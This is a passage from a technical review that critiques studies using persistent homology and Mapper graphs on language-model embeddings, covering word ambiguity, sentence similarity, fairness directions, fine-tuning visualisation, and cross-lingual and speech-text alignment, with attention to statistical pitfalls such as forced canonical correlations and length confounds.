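Merging two unrelated words leaves the neighbours farther away than merging two similar words does. Both kinds of merger pool the two words' frequencies, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and having unrelated meanings does seem to increase a word's distance from its neighbours. Natural words show the same order, which *Probing Lexical Ambiguity* (Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson, 2021) had found in some embeddings but not in others. This distance is still a poor guide to whether a particular word is ambiguous, since in the recipes merging two similar words left the neighbours as far away as those of natural homonyms.

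These distances also can't show whether the neighbours fall into separate pieces, as the pinched manifold requires, or are just farther away, as the averaging account would allow. Rawson and colleagues proposed giving each sense of an ambiguous word its own spelling, retraining the embedding, and repeating the topological measurement. This experiment could help, but they left it for future work.

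## Sentence meanings: comparing GPT, Word2Vec and Sentence-BERT vectors by shape

A method that works for word meanings may fail for sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same words for different events. In *Topological Interpretations of GPT-3*, Sun and Nelson (2023) treat each text as a cloud of word vectors and compare the clouds' shapes to find out whether texts with nearby vectors also have similar meanings. The experiment includes no record of what the texts mean, so it couldn't measure "the correlation between sentence vectors and their semantics", which Uchendu and Le write in their survey that the work derives.

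### Six tables of distances

Sun and Nelson took the first 100 texts from a public collection that OpenAI's GPT-2 model had generated. Each text is a sentence or a paragraph, and the longest has 243 words. Neighbouring texts are often about the same subject, such as the video game Dragon Age or politics in Ukraine.

Sun and Nelson represented every text in three ways. The GPT version has one vector of 768 numbers per token, so the third text becomes a cloud of 77 points. The code they name loads GPT-2's tokenizer and model, although the paper's title mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI had not released. They don't make clear whether the vectors come from GPT-2's fixed token table or from its hidden states.

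The second version uses Word2Vec trained on the 100 texts themselves, which contain at most 24,300 words, whereas Jakubowski and colleagues trained their static vectors on 65 million. It also pads every text to 243 rows, so short texts include filler rows that don't represent words. The third version uses Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. It produces one vector of 384 numbers for the whole text, which is a single point and so has no shape to measure.

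For each text, they computed one persistence diagram from the GPT vectors and one from the Word2Vec vectors. Within each model, they then measured the bottleneck distance (the largest gap between paired points under the best matching) between every two diagrams. Doing this separately for H0 and H1 gave four 100-by-100 tables of distances. A fifth table holds the cosine distances between the Sentence-BERT vectors, and a sixth holds word-level Levenshtein distances, which count the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

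Sun and Nelson first compared the tables by eye. The GPT table for loops looked most like the edit-distance table, and it also looked similar to the Word2Vec table for loops. The Sentence-BERT table had square blocks along its diagonal, which they attribute to neighbouring texts on the same topic. These blocks are the study's best evidence of meaning, but they come from cosine distance, not topology. Sun and Nelson mention no such blocks in the four topological tables.

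The captions also contradict the text about which topological table belongs to which model. The text assigns the tables with large values to GPT and those with small values to Word2Vec. The captions reverse this, and list GPT's largest loop distance as about 0.026. The text is right, because Sun and Nelson later report multiplying the Word2Vec loop distances by about 324 to bring them to the size of GPT's.

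Sun and Nelson also drew each table as a map of 100 points. They reported that the edit-distance map resembles GPT's H0 map and that the Sentence-BERT map resembles Word2Vec's, naming the models as the captions do. If the maps contain the same mix-up, the edit-distance map resembles Word2Vec's and the Sentence-BERT map resembles GPT's.

### Why every canonical correlation was perfect

Sun and Nelson compared the tables numerically using canonical correlation analysis, which takes two tables with the same rows, here the 100 texts. It forms a weighted sum of each table's columns, with weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Sun and Nelson left out the two H0 tables and compared the other four in all six pairings. In every pairing, the first and second pairs of sums both had a correlation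 of 1, which they write surprised them.

An example with two texts shows why the result is forced. Suppose one table has a single column with the value 3 for text A and 7 for text B, and another has a single column with 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Plotting one column against the other gives two points, and a straight line passes through any two points. The correlation is therefore exactly −1, and a negative weight turns it into 1. Any other values give the same result, as long as A and B differ in both tables.

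With three texts and two columns per table, two weights and a constant are enough to reproduce any three target values, so the correlation is again 1. In general, n − 1 independent columns are enough for n texts. Sun and Nelson had 100 texts and 100 columns in each table. If they had replaced one table with random numbers, or shuffled its rows so that every text was paired with the wrong one, the correlations would still have been perfect. The plots also show zero correlation between the first and second sums, because the method imposes this as a condition.

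Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, state the general rule that with M samples and two sets of m and n variables, at least m + n − M of the correlations equal one whenever that number is positive, whatever process produced the data. For Sun and Nelson this number is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, which is all of the correlations. The rule assumes that the data average zero. Subtracting an estimated average uses up one more sample, which is why two texts were already too few in the example. Having slightly more samples than variables doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulation with 20 variables in each set, Song and colleagues still found badly inflated correlations with 200 samples. They recommend first reducing each set to a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and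 then computing the correlations.

Other fields have had the same problem. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports an attempt to replicate an influential study that linked brain connectivity to symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but in a permutation test they were not significantly higher than values from shuffled data, and they fell to about zero on patients left out of the fitting. That analysis had about 1.3 patients per variable. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* reports that, across 100 such analyses from 31 brain-imaging publications, the number of samples per variable alone accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the reported correlations.

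A different measure avoids the forced result. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that the failure affects every similarity score that ignores invertible linear transformations, meaning any reversible stretching and mixing of the columns. Once there are at least as many independent columns as items, such a score can't tell one representation from another. They propose centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations and overall scale but not uneven stretching. For tables X and Y whose columns average zero, its linear version is

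CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose two embeddings each represent the same three texts with two coordinates per text. In the first embedding, texts 1 and 2 nearly coincide and text 3 is far away. In the second, texts 2 and 3 nearly coincide and text 1 is far away. Although the embeddings group the texts differently, canonical correlation analysis gives a perfect score of 1, while linear CKA gives about 0.25. CKA averages 0.5 over all six ways of pairing up the three texts, so 0.25 is below chance here. Without that baseline, it might look like weak agreement.

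### Hausdorff distances and their units

Sun and Nelson's other numerical comparison uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either of two sets to the nearest point in the other. They multiply one table by a factor α, because the tables have very different ranges, and choose the α that makes the distance smallest. The size of α shows which table they multiplied in each case.

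| Table left unchanged | Table multiplied by α | α | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT loops | Edit distance | 0.0391 | 6.75 |
| GPT loops | Word2Vec loops | 323.7 | 6.10 |
| GPT loops | Sentence-BERT | 5.69 | 6.57 |
| Word2Vec loops | Edit distance | 0.00014 | 0.019 |
| Word2Vec loops | Sentence-BERT | 0.0184 | 0.022 |
| Sentence-BERT | Edit distance | 0.0063 | 1.06 |

Each distance is in the units of the table left unchanged, so the results of 0.019 for Word2Vec and 6.75 for GPT do not show that Word2Vec agrees with the edit distances 350 times better. The three comparisons that leave GPT unchanged give 6 to 7, the two that leave Word2Vec unchanged give about 0.02, and the one that leaves Sentence-BERT unchanged gives about 1. Multiplying every GPT vector by ten would raise the first three distances to between 60 and 70 without changing the texts.

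Dividing by the largest entry of the unchanged table removes the units. Word2Vec's largest loop distance is about 0.026, so 0.019 and 0.022 are roughly 74 and 84 percent of it. Sentence-BERT's largest distance is 1.224, and 1.06 is about 86 percent of that. On this scale, the Word2Vec comparisons no longer look like close agreement. Sun and Nelson don't give the largest GPT loop distance, so the GPT values can't be rescaled in the same way.

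### Text length

The tables for GPT's loops and the edit distances look similar, and Sun and Nelson suggest that they are highly correlated. Text length could be the reason, because it affects both.

If two texts have no words in common, the edit distance between them is the number of words in the longer one. For example, turning "the cat sat" into "dogs run fast every morning" takes five edits: three replacements and two insertions. The largest edit distance in Sun and Nelson's table is 243, which is also the length of the longest text. So for texts that share few words, the distances in the table mostly reflect the length of the longer text in each pair.

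Length affects the persistence diagrams too. A cloud of n distinct points has n H0 bars, one of which never ends. Suppose one text has 77 tokens and another has 243, and all their finite bars have length 1. At least 166 of the longer text's bars are unmatched, and each counts as a mismatch of half its length, so the bottleneck distance is 0.5. If the texts had equal length and the same finite bar lengths, the distance would be 0. Loops depend less directly on the number of points, but a longer text is more likely to have a long-lived one. If a short text has no loops, its H1 distance from any other text is half the length of the other text's longest loop bar, whatever the two texts are about. Sun and Nelson didn't check how much of the resemblance remains among texts of equal length.

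Text length also affected a small experiment by Uchendu and Le. They took machine-generated texts with and without a watermark and turned the attention weights of BERT, a Google language model, into a graph for each text. They then correlated H0 features of these graphs with linguistic features such as coherence, readability, perplexity and length. The highest correlation was between the length of the text and the number of H0 values. Uchendu and Le take the correlations as a sign that topological features can capture semantic ones, though they add that this needs a more comprehensive study. Their strongest correlation doesn't support this idea, because each token adds a point to the graph and each point starts as its own piece, so longer texts almost automatically have more H0 values.

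Sentence-BERT represents each text with one vector, so texts no longer differ in their number of points, but their length can still affect the vectors. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that, across 790 texts, one of the 768 coordinates in the sentence encoder SONAR had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens, compared with an average absolute correlation of 0.20 for randomly chosen coordinates. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested another encoder on 4,410 examples, found no such coordinate, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift that encoder's cosine similarities much.

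The size of text length's effect on cosine similarity depends on the encoder. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With vectors averaged from DeBERTa, which was not trained on sentence similarity, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was trained on it, the mean rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

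Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier finding by Liu that conservative users' comments had become more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments had changed much less. To see how much of this was due to length, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. This placebo kept the lengths but removed the topics, authors and dates, and still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. The same procedure would work on Sun and Nelson's tables.

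### Audience ratings of TED talks

Showing that an embedding captures meaning requires an outside measure, not just a comparison with other embeddings. In *Persistence Homology of TEDtalk*, Das, Haque and Tanveer (2021) used viewer ratings. They collected transcripts of more than 2,300 TED talks and 14 kinds of rating, such as "funny", "persuasive" and "long-winded". They divided each rating by the number of views and split the talks at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time.

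The baseline predicts each rating from a vector of 200 numbers that a program called doc2vec makes from the whole transcript. For the topological version, Das and colleagues turned every sentence of a talk into a vector, so the talk became a cloud with one point per sentence. They computed the cloud's H1 diagram and converted it into a persistence image, a grid of 30 by 30 pixels that is brighter where there are more or longer bars. They gave the classifier the 900 pixel values along with the doc2vec vector. They repeated this with four sentence encoders and three kinds of classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 ratings.

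| Classifier | Without topology | With topology, range over four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.715 | 0.710–0.712 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.680–0.686 |
| Small neural network | 0.682 | 0.688–0.690 |

Adding topology slightly lowered the accuracy of the best classifier, the support vector machine, which improved on only two of the 14 ratings, "jaw-dropping" and "obnoxious". The neural network improved a little with all four encoders. Das and colleagues find this promising, but the network with topology was still less accurate than the support vector machine without it. They call the overall result negative and note that Michel, Ravichander and Rijhwani got a similar result in 2017 with clouds of word vectors.

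This is better evidence than any resemblance between tables, because the topological features could have helped and didn't. It counts against only one method, though, and that method may have discarded information before the classifier received it. As printed, the formula for the distance between two sentences is 1 − (cosine / π), which puts every distance between 0.68 and 1.32, so even identical sentences are 0.68 apart. The persistence image then blurs each bar with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a sixth of that range. If the program followed the formula, most loops would have blurred together in the image. Das and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that a talk has too few sentences to form a cloud with a clear shape.

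Even a positive result would have needed further controls. The sentence encoders are different models from doc2vec, so an improvement could have come from them rather than from topology. Adding the average of the sentence vectors to the baseline would separate the two effects.

### Ambiguous queries and the Nobel lectures

*Topological quantification of ambiguity in semantic search* (Barillot and De Castro, 2024) takes the idea that ambiguous words sit at irregular points and applies it to whole passages. In a semantic search, a program converts a query to a vector and returns the passages with the nearest vectors. An ambiguous query such as "I saw a crane" might be near some passages about birds and others about building sites. Barillot and De Castro expect the shape formed by the returned passages' vectors to reveal the ambiguity.

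Like Jakubowski and colleagues, they keep only the direction from the query to each of its 50 nearest passages and compute a persistence diagram from these directions. Their H0 measure is half the average bar length, and their H1 measure is based on the longest-lived loop. They vary the size of the neighbourhood by counting only passages within a certain multiple of the distance to the nearest one.

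Barillot and De Castro define ambiguity by counting topics. They call a query ambiguous, or "polysemic", if it contains fewer topics than any passage in the collection, and "multi-factual" if it combines the topics of several passages. But a query can have a single topic without being ambiguous. "A crane flew over the lake at sunset" is plainly about a bird, and they assign it only that topic. Under their definition, it would still be ambiguous in a collection whose passages all cover several topics, including birds.

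Barillot and De Castro first tested the idea in a simulation. They generated 64 random topic vectors with 256 coordinates each and built every artificial passage by adding several topics together with some noise. The two kinds of query differed by about 0.2 on the H0 measure and 0.05 on the H1 measure. They describe the topics as nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another), but the published procedure doesn't produce such vectors. Its last step sets half the coordinates of each topic to one and the rest to zero. Two such vectors share ones in about a quarter of their coordinates, so their cosine is about 0.5 rather than 0. The difference between the two kinds of query may remain after the procedure is corrected, but the published simulation doesn't test the assumption that topics are nearly orthogonal.

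For real text, Barillot and De Castro used 14 physics Nobel lectures, about 250,000 tokens in total. They cut the lectures into 919 chunks of about 250 tokens and, separately, into 320 chunks of about 750. They used short chunks to search the long ones as a stand-in for ambiguous queries, and long chunks to search the short ones as a stand-in for multi-factual queries. With all four embedding models (two from OpenAI, one from Google and one based on ModernBERT), the H0 measure was about 0.2 higher for the long queries, and their longest loops lasted longer. They conclude that the two measures "are only functions of the polysemy of the queries".

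The agreement between four models makes it unlikely that the difference is a quirk of one of them. But the design can't connect it to ambiguity, because the two conditions differ in other ways:

| | "Ambiguous" condition | "Multi-factual" condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query length | 250 tokens | 750 tokens |
| Length of the passages searched | 750 tokens | 250 tokens |
| Number of passages searched | 320 | 919 |
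| Share of them among the 50 nearest | 16% | 5% |

Any of these differences, or the varying number of passages inside the chosen neighbourhood, could change the average gap between neighbours. No one judged whether the short chunks were ambiguous, and a 250-token passage from a Nobel lecture usually gives plenty of context.

The direction of the effect is also a problem for the link with word meanings. Jakubowski and colleagues found higher H0 scores for words with more senses, but here the supposedly ambiguous queries have the lower scores. Barillot and De Castro still interpret their loops as support for the same picture of a pinched manifold. They report that simulation and experiment agree, but this is hard to check because the long queries are scenario 1 in the simulation and scenario 2 in the experiment.

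A more direct test would keep sentence length and collection size fixed and change only the ambiguity. For example, "I saw a crane" and "I saw a heron" have the same length and differ only in the last word. If the measures differed consistently across several hundred such pairs, length and collection size could not be the cause.

### A test against human ratings

Researchers could use the standard method for evaluating sentence embeddings to test whether the shape of a text's cloud reflects its meaning. In this method, people rate how similar pairs of sentences are in meaning, and researchers check whether a model's distances agree with the ratings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists ten collections of such ratings. The best known, the STS Benchmark, has 8,628 sentence pairs scored from 0 to 5, according to *Paraphrase Thought* (2018). *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained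 Transformer Models* (2024) follows the usual procedure, in which the cosine between two vectors is the model's score, with no further training. *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures* (2023) argues that a useful measure should at least put the pairs in roughly the same order as the human raters do.

The topological version would replace the cosine with the bottleneck or Wasserstein distance between the two texts' diagrams. Single sentences are too short for this, since a cloud of a dozen points rarely has a meaningful loop. The researchers would need rated texts of perhaps 150 tokens, all the same length, so that every cloud has the same number of points. If they cut longer texts to this length, people would have to rate the shortened versions, because cutting a text can change its meaning.

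The researchers should also compare the topological distance with a simpler measure, the cosine between the two texts' average word vectors, which *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) notes is a strong baseline. They should compute both measures from the same vectors and test whether the topological distance predicts the ratings among pairs with similar cosines. They should also include pairs like "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". With static vectors, such pairs have identical clouds, so the distance between them is zero even if people judge their meanings to be very different.

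Finally, they would shuffle the ratings among the pairs and recompute the correlation a thousand times, reshuffling each time. With 1,000 separate pairs, about 95 percent of the shuffled correlations would fall within 0.06 of zero. If the texts were of equal length and the correlation for the unshuffled ratings fell well outside that range, this would be evidence that the shape of a text's cloud is related to the text's meaning.

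## Fairness judgements and fine-tuning drawn as Mapper graphs

Mapper, which Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, summarises a point cloud as a graph in which every node is a list of particular words or sentences. A researcher can read the texts in any node, whereas a persistence diagram gives no way to look up the texts behind a bar. Fitz used Mapper to look for a moral concept in sentence embeddings, and the program TopoBERT uses it to show how a model changes during fine-tuning.

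### How Mapper builds a graph

Mapper works in four steps:

1. Project the points. A function called the lens gives each point a number, such as its position along some direction.
2. Cover the range of these numbers with overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, cluster the points by their distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if they share a point. Clusters from different intervals can share points because the intervals overlap.

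In this example, the data points are the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1, and the lens is horizontal position, which runs from −1 at nine o'clock to 1 at three o'clock. The intervals are −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6, and 0.4 to 1. The clustering rule links any two marks less than 0.6 apart, so it links only neighbouring marks.

- The left interval contains marks 7 to 11, which form one cluster.
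- The middle interval contains 11, 12 and 1 at the top and 5, 6 and 7 at the bottom, which form two clusters.
- The right interval contains marks 1 to 5, which form one cluster.

The top node shares mark 11 with the left node and mark 1 with the right node, and the bottom node shares mark 7 with the left node and mark 5 with the right node. The graph is a ring of four nodes, so it keeps the circle's loop. If we skipped step 3 and used the intervals as nodes, the graph would be a path with no loop, as *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) shows for a similar circle.

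The user chooses the lens, the intervals and the clustering rule, and a bad choice of any of them destroys the ring. If the lens is distance from the centre, all twelve marks get the same value and the graph is a single node. If the middle interval shrinks to between −0.4 and 0.4, it shares no marks with the others, and the graph splits into four separate nodes. If the clustering rule links marks up to 1.8 apart, the top and bottom clusters merge and the ring becomes a path. According to *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm* (2025), the most common lens is a projection onto principal components.

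### A fairness direction made from ten phrases

In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) used a lens designed to measure fairness. The data are several hundred sentences describing social situations, half of which people had judged fair and half unfair. Fitz turned each sentence into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an embedding model based on GPT-3.5. The lens comes from five pairs of short phrases, such as "it was joyous" and its opposite. The table gives the contrast in each pair:

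| Subject | Fair end | Unfair end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Responsible (misspelled "respondible") | Irresponsible |
| Emotion | Joyful | Sad |
| Effect on society | Good for society | Not good for society |
| Consequence for the person | Freedom and a reward | Prison and punishment |
| Effect in general | Beneficial | Harmful |

Fitz subtracts each unfair phrase's vector from its partner's vector and adds up the five differences. The sum is the fairness direction, and a sentence's position along it is its fairness score. Fitz uses this score as the Mapper lens and to colour the nodes.

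The resulting graph has a fair part and an unfair part, each with tangled edges. Fitz concludes that the sentence embeddings form two submanifolds, one for each kind of moral judgement, and that GPT models "induce an understanding of fairness during their training process".

Fitz writes in the text that no edges connect the two parts of this graph, but in the caption that the parts meet at a single cluster of morally ambiguous sentences, which would make the graph one connected piece. Fitz doesn't state the number of intervals, the overlap or the clustering rule, so readers can't redraw the graph with the same settings to check which description is right.

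### What the projection contributes

The colour would change smoothly from one end of the graph to the other with any lens, because the colour is the score, all the sentences in a node have similar scores, and edges only join nodes from overlapping intervals. A direction made from "it was Tuesday" minus "it was Friday" would also produce this pattern.

The graph does not always break between the two parts, but it can break even when the model's embedding space has no gap. A break appears wherever no sentence falls in the overlap between two intervals. Fitz's corpus contains sentences that people had labelled fair or unfair, with no neutral class, so few sentences may have scores near the middle. Suppose the vectors of all possible sentences filled a solid ball, and a researcher collected sentences only from two opposite ends. Mapper would draw two pieces because of how the researcher chose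 the sentences.

The agreement with human judgement is better evidence. Fitz coloured the graph by the human labels and reports that the sentences in one part are all fair and those in the other all unfair. The formula for the direction doesn't use the labels, so the agreement wasn't guaranteed. However, it shows only that fair and unfair sentences differ along one direction out of 1,536, which is a much weaker claim than that they form two submanifolds. A histogram of the scores would show the same difference.

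Separating fair from unfair also doesn't require a GPT model. In *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, Izzidien (2021) built a similar fairness vector from GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings and used it to sort verbs into fair and unfair. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.7 out of 100, and a refinement raised it to 97.0. If static embeddings can sort verbs this well, the separation of Fitz's sentences may reflect little more than which words tend to occur near "harm" and "reward".

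I also doubt that the direction measures fairness specifically, since none of the ten phrases mentions it and most of them contrast a good outcome with a bad one. "The thief was sent to prison" describes something many people would call fair, but it closely resembles a phrase at the unfair end. "The cheat was rewarded" describes something many would call unfair, but it resembles a phrase at the fair end. Scoring a few hundred sentences like these, where the outcome is fair but unpleasant or unfair but pleasant, would show whether the score tracks fairness or pleasantness.

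A natural null baseline for the graph is to redraw it many times with random directions as the lens, keeping the other settings fixed and colouring the nodes by the human labels. If fair and unfair sentences still end up in different parts of the graph, the separation doesn't depend on the fairness lens. Fitz argues that such a separation could hardly occur before training. Running the same sentences through an untrained model would test this.

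### Random directions as a baseline

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) include random lenses in a similar study, *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*. They took 10,753 tweets, each labelled offensive or not by five people, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Large (continued its training) to predict the majority label. They then drew Mapper graphs of the test tweets with six lenses. One was the direction from the average non-offensive tweet to the average offensive one, which plays the same role as Fitz's fairness direction.

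The table covers the 1,292 test tweets on which all five annotators agreed. A connected piece of the graph counts as pure if at least 90 percent of its tweets have the same human label. The last column gives the tweets that the clustering rule discarded as noise.

| Lens | Pure pieces | Tweets discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive direction | 82.9% | 20.0% |
| First principal component | 89.8% | 20.3% |
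| Vector length | 83.3% | 9.4% |
| Random direction 1 | 95.2% | 10.5% |
| Random direction 2 | 72.7% | 7.1% |

Of the two random directions, one gives purer pieces than the offensive direction and the other gives less pure ones, so the separation doesn't come from the choice of lens. Fitz would need this result, but it is less surprising here because the model had been trained on these labels.

The purity figures would be easier to interpret with another baseline that shuffles the labels among the tweets. Only 21 percent of these tweets are offensive, so two tweets picked at random have the same label about 67 percent of the time. The clustering rule allows clusters of two, and small pieces will often be pure by chance.

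The offensive direction discards about two to three times as many tweets as the random directions do. Rair and colleagues suggest that the discarded tweets are often ambiguous or near the boundary between the classes. Discarding such tweets makes the two classes look more separate than they are. Fitz's clustering rule could have had the same effect on morally ambiguous sentences.

Rair and colleagues also looked at tweets on which the annotators split three to two. Only 31.5 percent of the pieces there are pure by human label, but 98 percent are pure by the model's prediction. They think this shows that the model makes confident decisions about whole regions even where people disagree. They report the same pattern for other models, but the size of the gap varies a lot. For BERT-Base, 59 percent of the pieces are pure by prediction on these tweets, and the two kinds of purity are almost equal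 on the unanimous tweets.

### Watching a model learn prepositions

*TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive program that draws Mapper graphs of a model's hidden states during fine-tuning. In the main task, the model learns to label prepositions by meaning, with labels such as "Cost", "Topic" and "Identity". Each point is the hidden state of one preposition in one sentence. By default, the lens is the length of the vector, with 50 intervals that each overlap the next by half. This lens doesn't use the labels, so it can't sort prepositions by label the way a fairness lens sorts sentences by fairness.

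Each node appears as a pie chart of its labels. Rathore and colleagues define its purity as

purity = 1 − H(node) / H(uniform),

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are mixed. A node with one label has purity 1, and a node with every label in equal amounts has purity 0. If there were four possible labels, a node split evenly between two of them would have purity 0.5.

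Rathore and colleagues give an example from layer 9 of BERT-base after 50 updates, where an update is one adjustment of the model's weights. A chain of nodes there mixes the labels "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme", which have little to do with one another. Selecting the nodes displays the sentences with the preposition highlighted, and the sentences are about money. The researchers conclude that this shared subject confuses the model.

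An analyst can check several things about this explanation without leaving the program:

- whether other sentences with words like "dollars" also fall on the chain (by searching for a word or a label)
- whether the labels separate at a later update or in a different layer
- whether the chain survives a change in the number of intervals or their overlap

The program can't show that money words cause the confusion. That would take an intervention, such as replacing "dollars" with "apples" and checking whether the hidden state of the preposition moves off the chain.

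TopoBERT can also attach new examples to the graph. In one case, an example of "on" with the correct label "Topic" attaches to a chain of training examples labelled "Circumstance", and the model mislabels it as "Circumstance". All the examples on that chain are also uses of "on", so the model may be relying on the word more than on its context. The purity of the node an example attaches to helps to predict whether the model will label it correctly. The model is right about 80 percent of the time overall and more often on the examples that a rule based on node purity marks as correct, though the rule misses some correct ones.

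Average purity rises a lot between updates 5 and 70 and only slightly more by update 175. At layer 9, its correlation with accuracy on new examples is 0.930 across fine-tuning. This is limited evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated. The attachment test is more convincing, since it compares individual examples.

Researchers used to compare graphs from different stages of training by eye. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), which shares a senior author with TopoBERT, automates the comparison by linking nodes in the two graphs that contain the same inputs. This shows whether a cluster survives, splits or merges. It uses identical settings for both graphs to make their resolution comparable, but the resolution can still differ. If fine-tuning moves the points farther apart, the same clustering distance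 breaks them into more clusters.

### How much the settings matter

*A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) measured how Mapper's settings affect its graph of a rolled-up sheet with a hole cut in it. With the paper's lens, a correct graph has one loop.

| Number of intervals | Loops in the graph |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 |
| 24 | 26 |
| 28 | 28 |
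| 32 | 26 |
| 40 | 18 |

Narrow intervals contain few points. These points can split into several clusters by chance, and the overlaps between intervals then join the clusters into small false loops. The "topologically complex" tangles that Fitz sees in each half of the fairness graph could have formed this way.

The number of separate pieces is just as sensitive. Rair and colleagues found that their graphs broke into many small pieces when the overlap was 10 or 20 percent, and had many spurious edges when it was above 50 percent. They chose 40 intervals and 30 percent overlap after inspecting the graphs, and advise readers to trust comparisons between graphs more than the shape of any one graph. A different overlap could therefore change whether Fitz's graph has one piece or two.

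Several recent works try to automate these choices. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) searches for a region of settings where the graph is stable, and uses a statistical method to set the clustering rule. *MAPLE* (2026) sets the intervals from the data when the graph is used for prediction. The lens is harder to automate. *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need one, and finds only two earlier methods that don't require the user to supply a specific lens.

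Stability alone is a poor guide to the right settings. Sen and colleagues also tested Ball Mapper, a variant that replaces the lens and intervals with balls of a fixed radius around selected points. When they resampled the rolled-up sheet 50 times, the loop count varied by 8.8 percent with Ball Mapper and 14.9 percent with ordinary Mapper. But Ball Mapper's graphs had hundreds of loops, nearly all produced by the way the balls overlap.

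## Matching translations and unpaired audio by the shape of their embeddings

The words for dog and cat appear in similar sentences in English and French. Word embeddings are learned from such patterns of use, so the clouds of English and French word vectors may have much the same shape. If they do, a program could rotate one cloud until it fits the other and produce a dictionary without any example translations. The same reasoning applies to separate collections of recordings and texts in one language. Matching them this way would help with the many languages that have recordings but few transcripts.

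Some researchers look for the rotation that aligns the two clouds of embeddings, while others only compare the clouds' persistence diagrams. Unlike a distance between diagrams, a rotation gives a list of matched words that someone can check.

### How similar the clouds of two languages are

Two clouds of points are isometric if we can pair up their points so that the distances within one cloud match those within the other. Many programs that build bilingual dictionaries from unpaired text assume that the word embeddings of different languages are nearly isometric. According to *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, some researchers dispute this, and others reply that the differences come mostly from too little text or training.

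*The Shape of Word Embeddings* tests whether differences in shape between languages' embeddings contain information about the languages. It computes persistence diagrams for the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each of 81 Indo-European languages and builds family trees from the distances between the diagrams. It then compares each tree with a reference tree from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and repeats the comparison 100,000 times with the languages shuffled.

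Of 864 combinations of settings, 484 gave a tree closer to the reference than at least 95 percent of its shuffled copies. Chance would give about 43. The tests aren't independent, because they reuse the same embeddings, but the best tree was 6.87 standard deviations closer to the reference than the average of its shuffled copies. Embeddings of related languages therefore seem to have more similar shapes. This may be due to shared spellings and word endings, which affect fastText vectors, rather than to meaning. The method also doesn't correct for differences in scale between embeddings.

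The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the standard measure of how far two point clouds are from being isometric, but it is too hard to compute for large vocabularies. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (2019) instead uses the bottleneck distance between H0 diagrams, which is a lower bound on the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. A large bottleneck distance proves that two languages' clouds differ, but a small one doesn't show that they are similar, because the true distance can be much larger than the bound.

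### Aligning spoken and written words

Chung, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Cross-Modal Alignment of Speech and Text Embedding Spaces*, looked for the map directly. They trained Word2Vec on transcripts and a similar model, Speech2Vec, on recordings. Speech2Vec takes the sound of one word and learns to predict the sounds of the words around it. They then aligned the two sets of vectors in two stages:

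1. A linear map carries the speech vectors into the text space. A second network tries to tell the mapped speech vectors from real text vectors, and training adjusts the map until this becomes difficult.
2. The program looks for frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two sets. It treats these pairs as a dictionary and refits the map to them.

To test the map, they took a recording of a word, mapped its vector into the text space and looked up the nearest written word. The table gives the accuracy for English audiobooks.

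| Method | Text: transcripts of the audiobooks | Text: Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled recordings | 89.3% | – |
| Map fitted with a dictionary | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Map fitted without a dictionary | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| The same, with words found and grouped automatically | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with recordings cut into equal chunks | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Always guessing the most frequent word | 0.3% | 0.3% |

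Accuracy drops by only 1.7 points without a dictionary when the text comes from the audiobooks. However, Chung and colleagues still used the transcripts to cut the recordings into words and to average all the recordings of the same word. Without this help, accuracy falls by about half. The first column is also an easy case, since both embeddings come from the same sentences. With automatic segmentation and unrelated text, accuracy is 7.5 percent, which is low but 25 times the guessing rate.

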